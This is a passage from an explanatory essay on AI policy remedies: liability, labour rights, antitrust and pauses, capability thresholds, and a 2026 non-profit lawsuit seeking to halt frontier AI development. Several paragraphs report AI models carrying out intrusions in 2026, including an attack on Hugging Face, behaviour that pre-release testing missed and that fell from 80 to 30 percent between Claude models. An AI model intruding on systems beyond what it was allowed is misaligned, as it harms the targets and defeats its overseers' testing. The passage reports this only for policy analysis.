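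In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the essay, and three of the scenario's writers published a list of points they agreed on, in *Asterisk* magazine. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, regarded alignment as unsolved, and thought that AI should not control critical systems. They supported transparency and auditing, and wanted governments to be able to detect whether a company was secretly improving its AI very rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that an AI as capable as people at nearly everything, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. Two groups with opposite forecasts can therefore support the same inspection powers, because inspections would help show whose forecast was right.

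### What each remedy can reach

Bender told Gulan (2026) that legislators should strengthen existing rights that AI companies threaten, mainly in privacy, environmental protection and workers' ability to organise. She also wanted ways to verify authentic media. These remedies address harms that people can already document, and they don't depend on how capable models become.

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, which encourages precautions without prescribing specific ones. It works less well for very large harms, because a company can lose only what it owns and because nobody could sue after an extinction. Suppose a company worth $900 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is $9 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $9 billion on prevention.

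Labour rights and refusing to use AI give people a say before a dispute reaches court. Under the contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023, studios can't require a writer to use AI. Such an agreement protects people from their own employer's decisions, but not from software run by someone else. Refusal has the same limit, since Hugging Face couldn't have avoided the July attack by not buying OpenAI's products.

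Antitrust law addresses the concentration of power, which a perfectly obedient model could make worse. It can also obstruct a remedy that safety researchers favour. If competing companies agreed to pause, they would be agreeing to limit what they produce, which antitrust law usually forbids. Legislators could solve this by ordering the pause themselves or writing an exemption.

Under a capability threshold, a developer commits in advance to add safeguards or stop if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping to build a biological weapon. This can prevent harm that courts could not remedy. But companies have mostly written their own thresholds and run their own tests, and Anthropic failed to detect the behaviour behind the intrusions when it tested before release. Technical safeguards can reduce such behaviour, as the fall from 80 to 30 percent between Claude models suggests,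 but 30 percent is far too high for an agent with internet access. A pause gives researchers time to improve both thresholds and safeguards.

澎湃新闻's interview with Gebru, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), opens with the voluntary safety standard that President Trump and technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September. Because the standard is voluntary, it creates no liability and sets no binding threshold.

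### A consumer lawsuit over catastrophic risk

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The groups are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices. Such laws are a typical tool of AI ethics critics, but the groups are using them to seek the halt that many safety researchers want. Their evidence includes company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

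California's unfair competition law lets a judge order a company to stop a practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to respond to the practice, which may help the non-profits. They still have to persuade a judge that developing a model is an unfair business practice even if the model hasn't yet injured anyone, and judges are usually reluctant to halt an entire line of research.

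The suit also puts the companies in an awkward position, because standing by their warnings would help the plaintiffs show that the danger is serious, while calling the warnings speculative would support Gebru's charge of exaggeration. They could consistently answer that the danger is real but that stopping only the companies within reach of a California court would leave others to continue. The plaintiffs need more than the executives' words, because a forecast about future AI doesn't prove that a particular company is acting unfairly now. The records of the 2026 intrusions would be better evidence, since they concern what the companies' models have already done.
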